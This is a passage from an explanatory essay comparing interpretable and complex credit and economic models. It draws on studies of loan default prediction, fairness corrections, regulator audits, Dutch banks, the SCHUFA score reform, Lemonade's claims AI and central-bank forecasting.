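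The best evidence from lending comes from *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021), which used about 300,000 US credit card accounts with 518 variables each. XGBoost reached an AUC of 0.867, logistic regression 0.863, and two neural networks 0.850 and 0.864. The linear formula therefore predicted almost as well as the best model, much as in the two credit datasets where a black-box model did no better than an additive one. But a person cannot follow a formula with 518 terms.

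Reducing the number of variables increased the error far more than switching to a linear model did. The average squared error was 0.093 for XGBoost, 0.096 for a linear model with all the variables and 0.110 for a linear model with only five. Leaving variables out accounted for about 85 per cent of the gap between the five-variable model and XGBoost. The five-variable model even did worse than a commercial credit score used alone, which had an error of 0.103.

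Blattner and colleagues also compare whom each model would accept if a lender approved everyone with a predicted default risk of 15 per cent or less. In a good economy, XGBoost accepted 53.4 per cent of the people who went on to default and 89.7 per cent of those who repaid. The five-variable model accepted 63.2 per cent of those who defaulted and 88.2 per cent of those who repaid.

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 15 per cent of them would default. The lender using the five-variable model would accept about 147 more defaulters and refuse about 123 more people who would have repaid. If it earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $1,700 on a default, its profit would fall from about $926,000 to $640,000. The five-variable model is very crude, and an additive model with 30 well-chosen inputs would probably cost the lender much less, though Blattner and colleagues did not test one.

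### Accuracy and fairness together

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, found a larger gap in 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network had an AUC of 0.792. The network would correctly rank about 58 more of every 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter than logistic regression would.

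The network was also less fair to a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic group. Alcarva measured disparate impact by dividing the group's acceptance rate by that of other applicants, so a ratio of 1 means equal acceptance rates. The ratio was 0.67 for logistic regression and 0.58 for the network. If the lender accepted 60 of every 100 other applicants, it would accept about 40 of every 100 from the disadvantaged group with logistic regression and 35 with the network. Both models accepted the group at a lower rate even though neither used sensitive characteristics directly, so an interpretable model can discriminate too.

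Two methods largely corrected the disparity. Reweighing, which gives some past cases more weight in training, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 0.011. Adversarial debiasing, which penalises a model if a second model can predict an applicant's group from its outputs, raised the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, still well above the uncorrected logistic regression's. Both ratios exceed the four-fifths threshold that US officials use as a rule of thumb in hiring. But the lender needs to know which group past applicants belonged to.

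These results are evidence against the idea that a lender must choose a simple model to be fair. They are weaker evidence of how much performance a lender loses by choosing an interpretable model, because Alcarva compared the network with ordinary logistic regression. An interpretable model with learned curves for individual variables and terms for a few pairs of variables might have narrowed the 0.058 gap.

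### The case for auditing complex models

Blattner and colleagues argue that a regulator may do better by letting lenders use complex models and checking them in the right place. They prove this in a mathematical model of a regulator and a lender who want different things. It makes these assumptions:

- The lender wants the most accurate predictions, measured by average squared error.
- The regulator can see only a linear summary of the lender's model, showing how its predictions vary with a few chosen variables.
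- Unless the regulator imposes a simple formula, the lender can use any function of the applicant's data that fits the required summary.
- The regulator knows how applicants' data relate to repayment.
- The regulator also wants a small squared error, but compared with its own preferred estimates or for a different mix of applicants.

If the two disagree only about the mix of applicants, the regulator should leave the lender free, because a flexible model can be right about every type at once. If they disagree about the estimates themselves, an audit beats a simple formula when

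min E[(f − f\* − xβ)²] < min E[(f\* − xβ)²]

Here f is the lender's preferred estimate, f\* is the regulator's, x is the set of variables the regulator can see, and E is the average over applicants. On each side, β takes the values that minimize the error. An audit is better if a few variables describe the *disagreement* between the two estimates more accurately than they describe the regulator's preferred estimate.

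The lender's network shows how this can go either way. Suppose the four types of applicant are equally common. The regulator can impose an additive formula, or it can let the lender keep its network but require a linear summary with the effects of missed payments and card use that the regulator would choose. The table lists the estimates for people with neither mark, missed payments only, high card use only, and both:

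| What the regulator believes | Regulator's estimates (%) | Result of the additive formula | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a recession, high card use will add another 10 points | 5, 12, 18, 45 | 0, 17, 23, 40 | 5, 12, 18, 45 |
| The extra 20 points for both marks came from one factory closure | 5, 12, 8, 15 | 5, 12, 8, 15 | 10, 7, 3, 20 |

In the recession case, the disagreement concerns one variable, so the audit corrects it completely and preserves the useful interaction. The additive formula is wrong by 5 points for everyone. In the factory case, the regulator's model is simple and the disagreement is about the interaction, which a linear summary cannot show. The lender's network passes the audit but is still wrong by 5 points for everyone, and it would refuse the applicant with both marks, whom the regulator would accept.

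Blattner and colleagues also prove that an audit should use the variables that best describe the disagreement, and not those that best summarise the lender's model. If the regulator wants equal treatment of ethnic groups, these are the variables that best predict which group someone belongs to. They tested this on the credit card data, with five variables in each audit:

| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates between majority and minority applicants | Average squared error |
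|---|---|---|
| XGBoost without limits | 4.5 points | 0.0934 |
| Linear model with five variables | 1.8 points | 0.1103 |
| XGBoost with a general audit | 0.9 points | 0.1025 |
| XGBoost with a targeted audit | About 0 | 0.1031 |

Both audited models were fairer and more accurate than the five-variable one. Audited complex models also did better when the regulator worried about a recession instead, and the same was true with ten or twenty variables. But the targeted audit removed more than half of XGBoost's accuracy advantage, leaving it with the same error as the commercial credit score alone.

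### Which facts would decide between them

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they mean different things by a simple model. Blattner and colleagues mean a linear formula with a handful of variables. Rudin's interpretable models include the challenge team's, which had 23 inputs, each with its own steps. Evidence that a five-variable formula predicts badly therefore doesn't show that a model like the challenge team's would too.

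It would help most to know how much less accurate the best interpretable model is than the network on the lender's own applicants. A lender that has never built an interpretable model cannot know whether it needs its network. Rudin's second, weaker proposal would supply this figure by requiring any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

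A regulator would also have to know which summary to require. In the experiment, the regulator calculated it by training its own XGBoost model on the lender's data. A real regulator may have neither the data nor the staff to do this. If it cannot identify the problematic variables in advance, as when a network has learned the effect of a factory closure, it is more likely to notice the mistake in a model it can read.

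*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) claims that it is much harder to tell whether a black box is biased than whether an interpretable model is. This is doubtful for unequal approval rates, which can be measured without looking inside the model. It is more plausible for the cause of those rates, which someone has to find to judge whether the disparity is justified.

Finally, it matters whom the explanation is meant to help. In Blattner and colleagues' model, an explanation is useful only if it brings the lender's choices closer to the regulator's. A successful audit may give a refused applicant a fairer decision, but nothing more. The lender must still give her the true reasons for the refusal, which it can read directly from an additive model but has to reconstruct from a network.

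If the network's advantage is 0.004 in AUC, as XGBoost's was over logistic regression on the credit card data, that extra work and the risk of getting the reasons wrong are hard to justify. An advantage of 0.058 is a serious argument for the network, because a less accurate model would also refuse more people who would have repaid. But the lender should first check whether an interpretable model with learned curves and a few pair terms would match the network's accuracy.

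## What lenders, insurers and economic forecasters have adopted

Many banks still use logistic regression, so they have not had to choose between a neural network and an interpretable model. The law may be the reason, but a bank could also keep an old model because it predicts well enough or because staff know how to maintain it.

A company can respond to demands for explanation by keeping a simple model, by adding explanations to a complex one, or by using complex models only where it owes people less explanation. If legal duties drive these choices, the same company would probably use simpler models for lending than for tasks where customers cannot demand reasons.

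### Dutch banks in 2021

Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, found roughly this pattern when they interviewed 21 employees of three large Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities:

| Use | What the banks described | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages and consumer credit | At one bank, logistic regression with about 10 variables. At another, a newer model that also reads customers' transactions | Mostly simple models, alongside older rules |
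| Calculating capital | Logistic regression with 10 to 15 variables | A simple model |
| Detecting money laundering | Several machine learning models, one of them with SHAP reports for the investigators | Complex models with explanations |

Dutch lending standards limit how much a bank may lend to someone in a given financial position. Most refusals followed from these limits, so the bank could cite the rule as its reason, and the duty to give borrowers reasons was not the main obstacle. The bank with the mortgage model hid the model's workings from the employees who used it so that they could not game it.

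Supervision mattered more for capital models. A bank had to run a new model alongside the old one for at least three years before it could get approval, and the first bank to try a new method could expect the approval itself to take at least 18 months. Interviewees thought the likely improvement was too small to justify this.

For detecting money laundering, the supervisor accepted any type of model that a bank could explain internally and to the authority. The explanation was for a trained investigator, who checked each alert against other evidence. Customers get no explanation, because EU law forbids banks from telling them that they have been reported.

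This fits the idea that the law drives the choice of model, but complex models could also help more with some tasks than others. The new money-laundering models produced fewer false alarms and missed fewer suspicious transactions. The banks considered traditional models adequate for many other tasks, which was one of five reasons they gave for adopting AI slowly. The others were the time needed to learn new models and explanation methods, uncertainty about what regulators would allow, reluctance to use complex systems with customers, and the difficulty of maintaining them.

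The supervisors said that in principle they did not prohibit any type of model. Kuiper and colleagues suspect that banks did not build complex models because they did not know which ones would be acceptable, while supervisors could not say which were acceptable until a bank had built one.

### Explanation methods become common

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75 per cent of UK financial firms said they used AI. About four-fifths of those firms used some explanation method, most often a ranking of the inputs or Shapley values. But only 34 per cent said they fully understood the AI they used. Another 46 per cent said they understood it only partly, often because they had bought the system from another company.

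Only 2 per cent of the uses that firms reported made decisions entirely without human input. Firms named data protection as the greatest regulatory constraint, but data protection covers much more than explanations. The survey also included tools for searching documents and answering customers, so it doesn't show how many lenders had replaced their scorecards.

### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

In March 2026, the German credit bureau SCHUFA launched a simple score that adds up points for twelve criteria and runs from 100 to 999. The previous method drew on about 250 pieces of data, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. SCHUFA calls the new score the first completely transparent credit score in the world.

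SCHUFA's criteria include missed payments, recent credit enquiries, the age of a person's oldest credit card and time at the current address. It gives no points for the first seven months at an address, 63 points from the tenth year and 94 from the twentieth. People who have a mortgage, or guarantee someone else's, get 55 points. Someone who leaves a rented flat after 12 years and buys a house with a mortgage therefore loses 63 points and gains 55, so their score falls by 8 if nothing else changes.

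Anyone can do this sum without needing an explanation from SCHUFA. But a person loses the same 63 points whether they moved for a better job or because they could no longer pay the rent. A more complex model might use other information in the file to distinguish these cases.

SCHUFA was already using logistic regression, not a neural network, before this change. heise online's *NextGen Scoring*, a report on an early version of the project, says that the company would keep using it. SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, ruled out complex AI models because they would make scores harder to explain. The old system was opaque because SCHUFA kept the weights secret, maintained more than 50 different scores, and used factors that interacted. Applying for a credit card at a new bank could affect six factors at once, and the company wanted to reduce that number to two or three.

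According to heise online, SCHUFA found that newer data made its score better at separating good risks from bad, but that removing factors that were hard to explain cancelled out the improvement. The new score would therefore predict about as well as the old one. SCHUFA made these findings itself, before it had settled on a final model.

### Whether the courts caused the change

SCHUFA says it introduced the score because consumers' behaviour has changed since it introduced the previous scores in 2016, and because people want control over their data. Its explanation does not mention the courts. Huertas notes that SCHUFA calls its reforms voluntary, while commentators think the CJEU's rulings made greater transparency unavoidable.

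The project began in 2022, so the CJEU's first ruling on credit scores, in December 2023, cannot have prompted it. But SCHUFA already knew when the project began that it might lose, because a court in Wiesbaden had referred the case to the CJEU in October 2021. Changes in consumer behaviour are a good reason to update a score, but they do not explain why SCHUFA chose to publish the points.

In the same case, the Wiesbaden court ruled in November 2025 that SCHUFA had to explain the score of 85.96 per cent that preceded the refusal of a €5,000 loan, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. SCHUFA had already announced that it would publish the method behind its new score, so the judges saw no plausible reason to keep the explanation of the old one secret.

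Germany's Federal Court of Justice was less demanding in October 2026. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, describes one claimant who had received a table in which his estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent for enquiries from the same bank. A lower court had ordered SCHUFA to disclose how it weighted the data. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, criticises the Federal Court for overturning that decision and limiting the right to a detailed explanation to people whose score has harmed them. The court did make such harm easier to prove. If a company refuses a contract soon after receiving a score, judges will presume that the score was the cause.

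SCHUFA publishes its points for everyone, including people whom nobody has refused, which is more than the Federal Court required. Legal pressure probably influenced the reform's timing and direction, but it does not fully explain how far SCHUFA went. A new German scoring law has imposed further transparency requirements since 20 November, so SCHUFA may also have published early to prepare.

### What the public score leaves out

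A borrower who looks up her new SCHUFA score may not see the score her bank used. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, about a quarter of the companies that used its industry scores have switched to the new one, including only eight of its 100 largest customers. Banks have until the end of 2028 to switch, but they generally need their supervisor's approval first, which can delay even a change to a simpler model.

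Banks can also buy a separate mortgage score with other criteria and weights, and business customers can get additional data from a pool of up to 40 features, according to reporting by the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the broadcaster NDR cited in IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026). The article acknowledges that a bank needs more information for a €500,000 mortgage than for a €5,000 loan, but argues that the extra products undermine SCHUFA's promise of transparency. SCHUFA disputes this, according to dpa-AFX's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026). If a bank fed the additional data into its own opaque network, a refused applicant could learn little about the decision from the published points.

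Even people who can see the points may find them unreasonable. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a collection of complaints published by vzbv, Germany's federation of consumer organisations, includes the case of a person who scored 695 despite having more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts. Another person asked what their flat had to do with their finances. SCHUFA answers that people who have moved recently run into payment difficulties more often. That explains why the criterion helps to predict defaults, but not why someone with ample savings should lose points for moving.

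vzbv selected striking cases, so the complaints do not show how common such problems are. SCHUFA's own figures, which Huertas cites, are that 83 per cent of people stayed in the same score class, 9 per cent moved up and 8 per cent moved down.

### Who gains and loses credit

Simpler models may be easier to explain but leave some people without loans. *Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring* (Bauer, Franke and colleagues, 2026), a policy letter from the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, argues that rules on explanation help determine who gets credit and which lenders can compete. Lenders that cannot predict what they will have to disclose protect themselves by simplifying their models, avoiding certain techniques and turning away unusual applicants.

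Suppose two recent immigrants have equally short credit files, but one has an 8 per cent risk of default and the other 28 per cent. A scorecard based only on the files might estimate 18 per cent for both, and a lender with a limit of 15 per cent would refuse both. A network that also uses their bank transactions might identify the safer borrower. In their longer paper from 2025, Bauer and colleagues call it a paradox that the models best able to identify such people's strengths are often the hardest to explain.

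Explanation rules could also favour large lenders. If preparing explanations costs €500,000 a year, a lender with a million applications spends 50 cents on each, while one with 50,000 spends €10. But Bauer and colleagues argue that clear reasons can make it easier for customers to compare lenders and switch, while secrecy protects companies that already have a strong position. Lenders also know that what they tell one customer may soon reach their competitors, which may discourage them from using highly opaque models.

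Bauer and colleagues propose reducing the cost and uncertainty through accredited intermediaries that would examine lenders' models confidentially. Each intermediary would write an explanation for the consumer and a separate report for the supervisor on the model's overall behaviour, stability and fairness. It could not certify explanations of a model it had helped design. An intermediary that earned most of its fees from a few large lenders would still have a reason to please them, so the proposal includes closer scrutiny in such cases.

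The policy letter contains no new data on how many borrowers lose access to credit. SCHUFA's reform fits the prediction that companies will simplify their models. But it provides little evidence that this harms borrowers, because the company reports that its new score predicts about as well as the old one.

### An insurer that promised not to automate refusals

In a 2024 report by the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, half of the non-life insurers surveyed and about a quarter of the life insurers said they used AI.

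Public distrust can limit how an insurer uses AI. In May 2021 the American insurer Lemonade wrote on Twitter that its AI analysed customers' claim videos for signs of fraud and could pick up "non-verbal cues". Critics feared that it was judging people by their faces or disabilities. Lemonade deleted the posts, denied using physical features to reject claims, and said that it never let AI refuse a claim or cancel a policy.

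Lemonade said in its 2020 prospectus, however, that its claims bot paid or declined about a third of claims without human intervention. The two statements are compatible only if the automatic refusals came from fixed rules, such as a check that the loss exceeded the customer's deductible.

Confining a model to approvals is a sensible way to reduce the need for explanations, but it doesn't remove it. If the AI decides which claims are paid instantly and which go to an employee, some honest customers will wait longer without knowing why. Lemonade made its promise in response to criticism, not a court order, so the promise is better evidence that trust matters than that the law requires such a limit.

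### Forecasts that decide nobody's application

No one has a legal right to a personal explanation of an inflation forecast. If legal duties to individuals were the main obstacle to using opaque models, one would expect central banks to have adopted such models much more readily than lenders.

Economists at the European Central Bank wrote in 2023 that its forecasting models were still overwhelmingly linear. Michele Lenza, Inès Moutachaker and Joan Paredes tested a more flexible model that combined many decision trees to forecast euro area inflation. It performed about as well as the best linear models and surveys of professional forecasters. Its forecasts also closely resembled the bank's official ones, which suggests that staff were already correcting the linear models with their own judgement. A central bank may therefore keep simple models because complex ones add little, even though,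 unlike a lender, it has no refused applicants who need a reason.

Complex models had a clearer advantage in a Bank of England study of financial crises by Kristina Bluwstein and colleagues (2020). Using data on 17 countries from 1870 to 2016, they found that machine learning generally predicted crises better than logistic regression. They then used Shapley values to identify the most important warning signs, which included rapid credit growth and a small or negative gap between long-term and short-term interest rates.

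Economists could compare these signs with existing theories of how crises begin. A correct warning without reasons would have been less useful, because officials would not have known whether to restrain lending, examine banks' exposure to interest rates, or do something else. The Shapley values do not prove that either factor causes crises, but they can help identify what to investigate.

### Two networks for a fire sale

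Another way to make a network useful to economists is to give part of it an economic meaning before training. Cao, Amini and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Inverse Demand Function with Explainable Dual Neural Networks*, did this for crises in which banks have to sell assets quickly. The sales lower the assets' price, so other banks that own them lose money and may have to sell too. Outsiders can usually see the initial shock and the final price, but not how much each bank sold.

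Cao and colleagues therefore connect two networks. The Liquidation Net takes the shocks to the banks and estimates how much of each asset each bank sells. The model then calculates total sales of asset m as

ℓ̂ₘ = Σₙ aₙₘ ℓ̄ₙₘ

where aₙₘ is the amount of the asset that bank n holds and ℓ̄ₙₘ is the network's estimate of sales per unit held. The Price Net turns these totals into prices. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the error in the final prices, so it does not need data on the sales. Non-negative weights ensure that a larger shock never reduces estimated sales and that larger sales never raise the price.

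They tested the design on a simulated system of two banks and one asset with a normal price of 1, using three possible relationships between sales and price. The table converts their results into typical errors (the root of the average squared error), as a percentage of the normal price:

| Model | Straight line | Exponential curve | Arctangent curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two linked networks | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.02% |
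| The same, but with a straight line in place of the Price Net | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.35% |
| Linked networks that also see the true sales | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.02% |

The flexible Price Net helped most with the arctangent curve, where the straight line's error was about 14 times as large. The estimated sales had a correlation of more than 0.999 with the true sales, which the networks had never seen.

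Estimated sales can correlate highly with true sales and still be the wrong size. Suppose the true price is 1 − 0.15ℓ, where ℓ is total sales. If the Liquidation Net doubles every sales figure and the Price Net uses 0.075 instead of 0.15, the predicted prices stay the same, so training on prices cannot reveal the mistake. To correct the scale, Cao and colleagues use banks' balance sheets to calculate sales under the smallest and largest shocks, then stretch the estimates to fit that range.

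A second test simulated two assets, where selling one also slightly lowered the price of the other. The true effects on the first asset's price were −0.15 from its own sales and −0.015 from sales of the other asset. The estimates derived from the networks were −0.149 and −0.015. The test detected the smaller effect but measured it imprecisely, with a standard error of 0.007, which implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.029 to −0.001.

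Cao and colleagues wanted their model to help financial authorities design stress tests and policies. They objected that explanations added after training often help engineers debug a model without showing what it means financially. With their model, an official can see the estimated sales and plot how the price responds to them, although the weights inside each network remain hard to read.

An official could also use the intermediate step to examine a rescue. If banks sell two units, the price falls to 0.70 in the straight-line case. If the central bank buys one of them, the official can enter net sales of one into the Price Net and get 0.85. A single network that went directly from shocks to prices would have no input for the purchase. The true price might be higher still, because banks would need to sell less once the price stopped falling, and the Liquidation Net has learned only how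 they behave without a rescue.

All of this evidence comes from simulations with two banks and no measurement errors. In a real crisis, nobody could easily check whether the estimated sales were right, and the model might attribute a fall in prices to sales when the cause was something else, such as bad news about the asset.

### Legal duty, understanding and trust

Legal duty, scientific understanding and trust require different kinds of explanation. Suppose the extra 20 points in the lender's network came from a single factory closure. The lender would meet its duty to give accurate reasons by telling a refused applicant that the combination of missed payments and high card use counted against her. An economist would want to know about the closure. The reasons given to the applicant might also persuade a loan officer to trust the network, even though its estimate was wrong.

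Trust is therefore the least reliable of the three reasons to think an explanation is good. Bauer and colleagues say it is widely assumed that people more readily trust a system that gives reasons, and note that explanation tools have had mixed results in helping people work with AI. A company that mainly wants customers' confidence can choose an explanation that sounds reasonable or, like Lemonade, promise that a person will make the unwelcome decisions. A reassuring but false explanation would not help a central bank understand a crisis.

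A change in the law would also affect these motives differently. If supervisors dropped their approval rules for capital models, Dutch banks might well adopt more complex models, since they were already running pilots in 2021. Abolishing borrowers' right to be given reasons would probably have changed less at those banks, because most refusals were already based on the lending standards and the older models worked well enough. Central banks would still want explanations, because their officials have to choose a policy and defend it in public.
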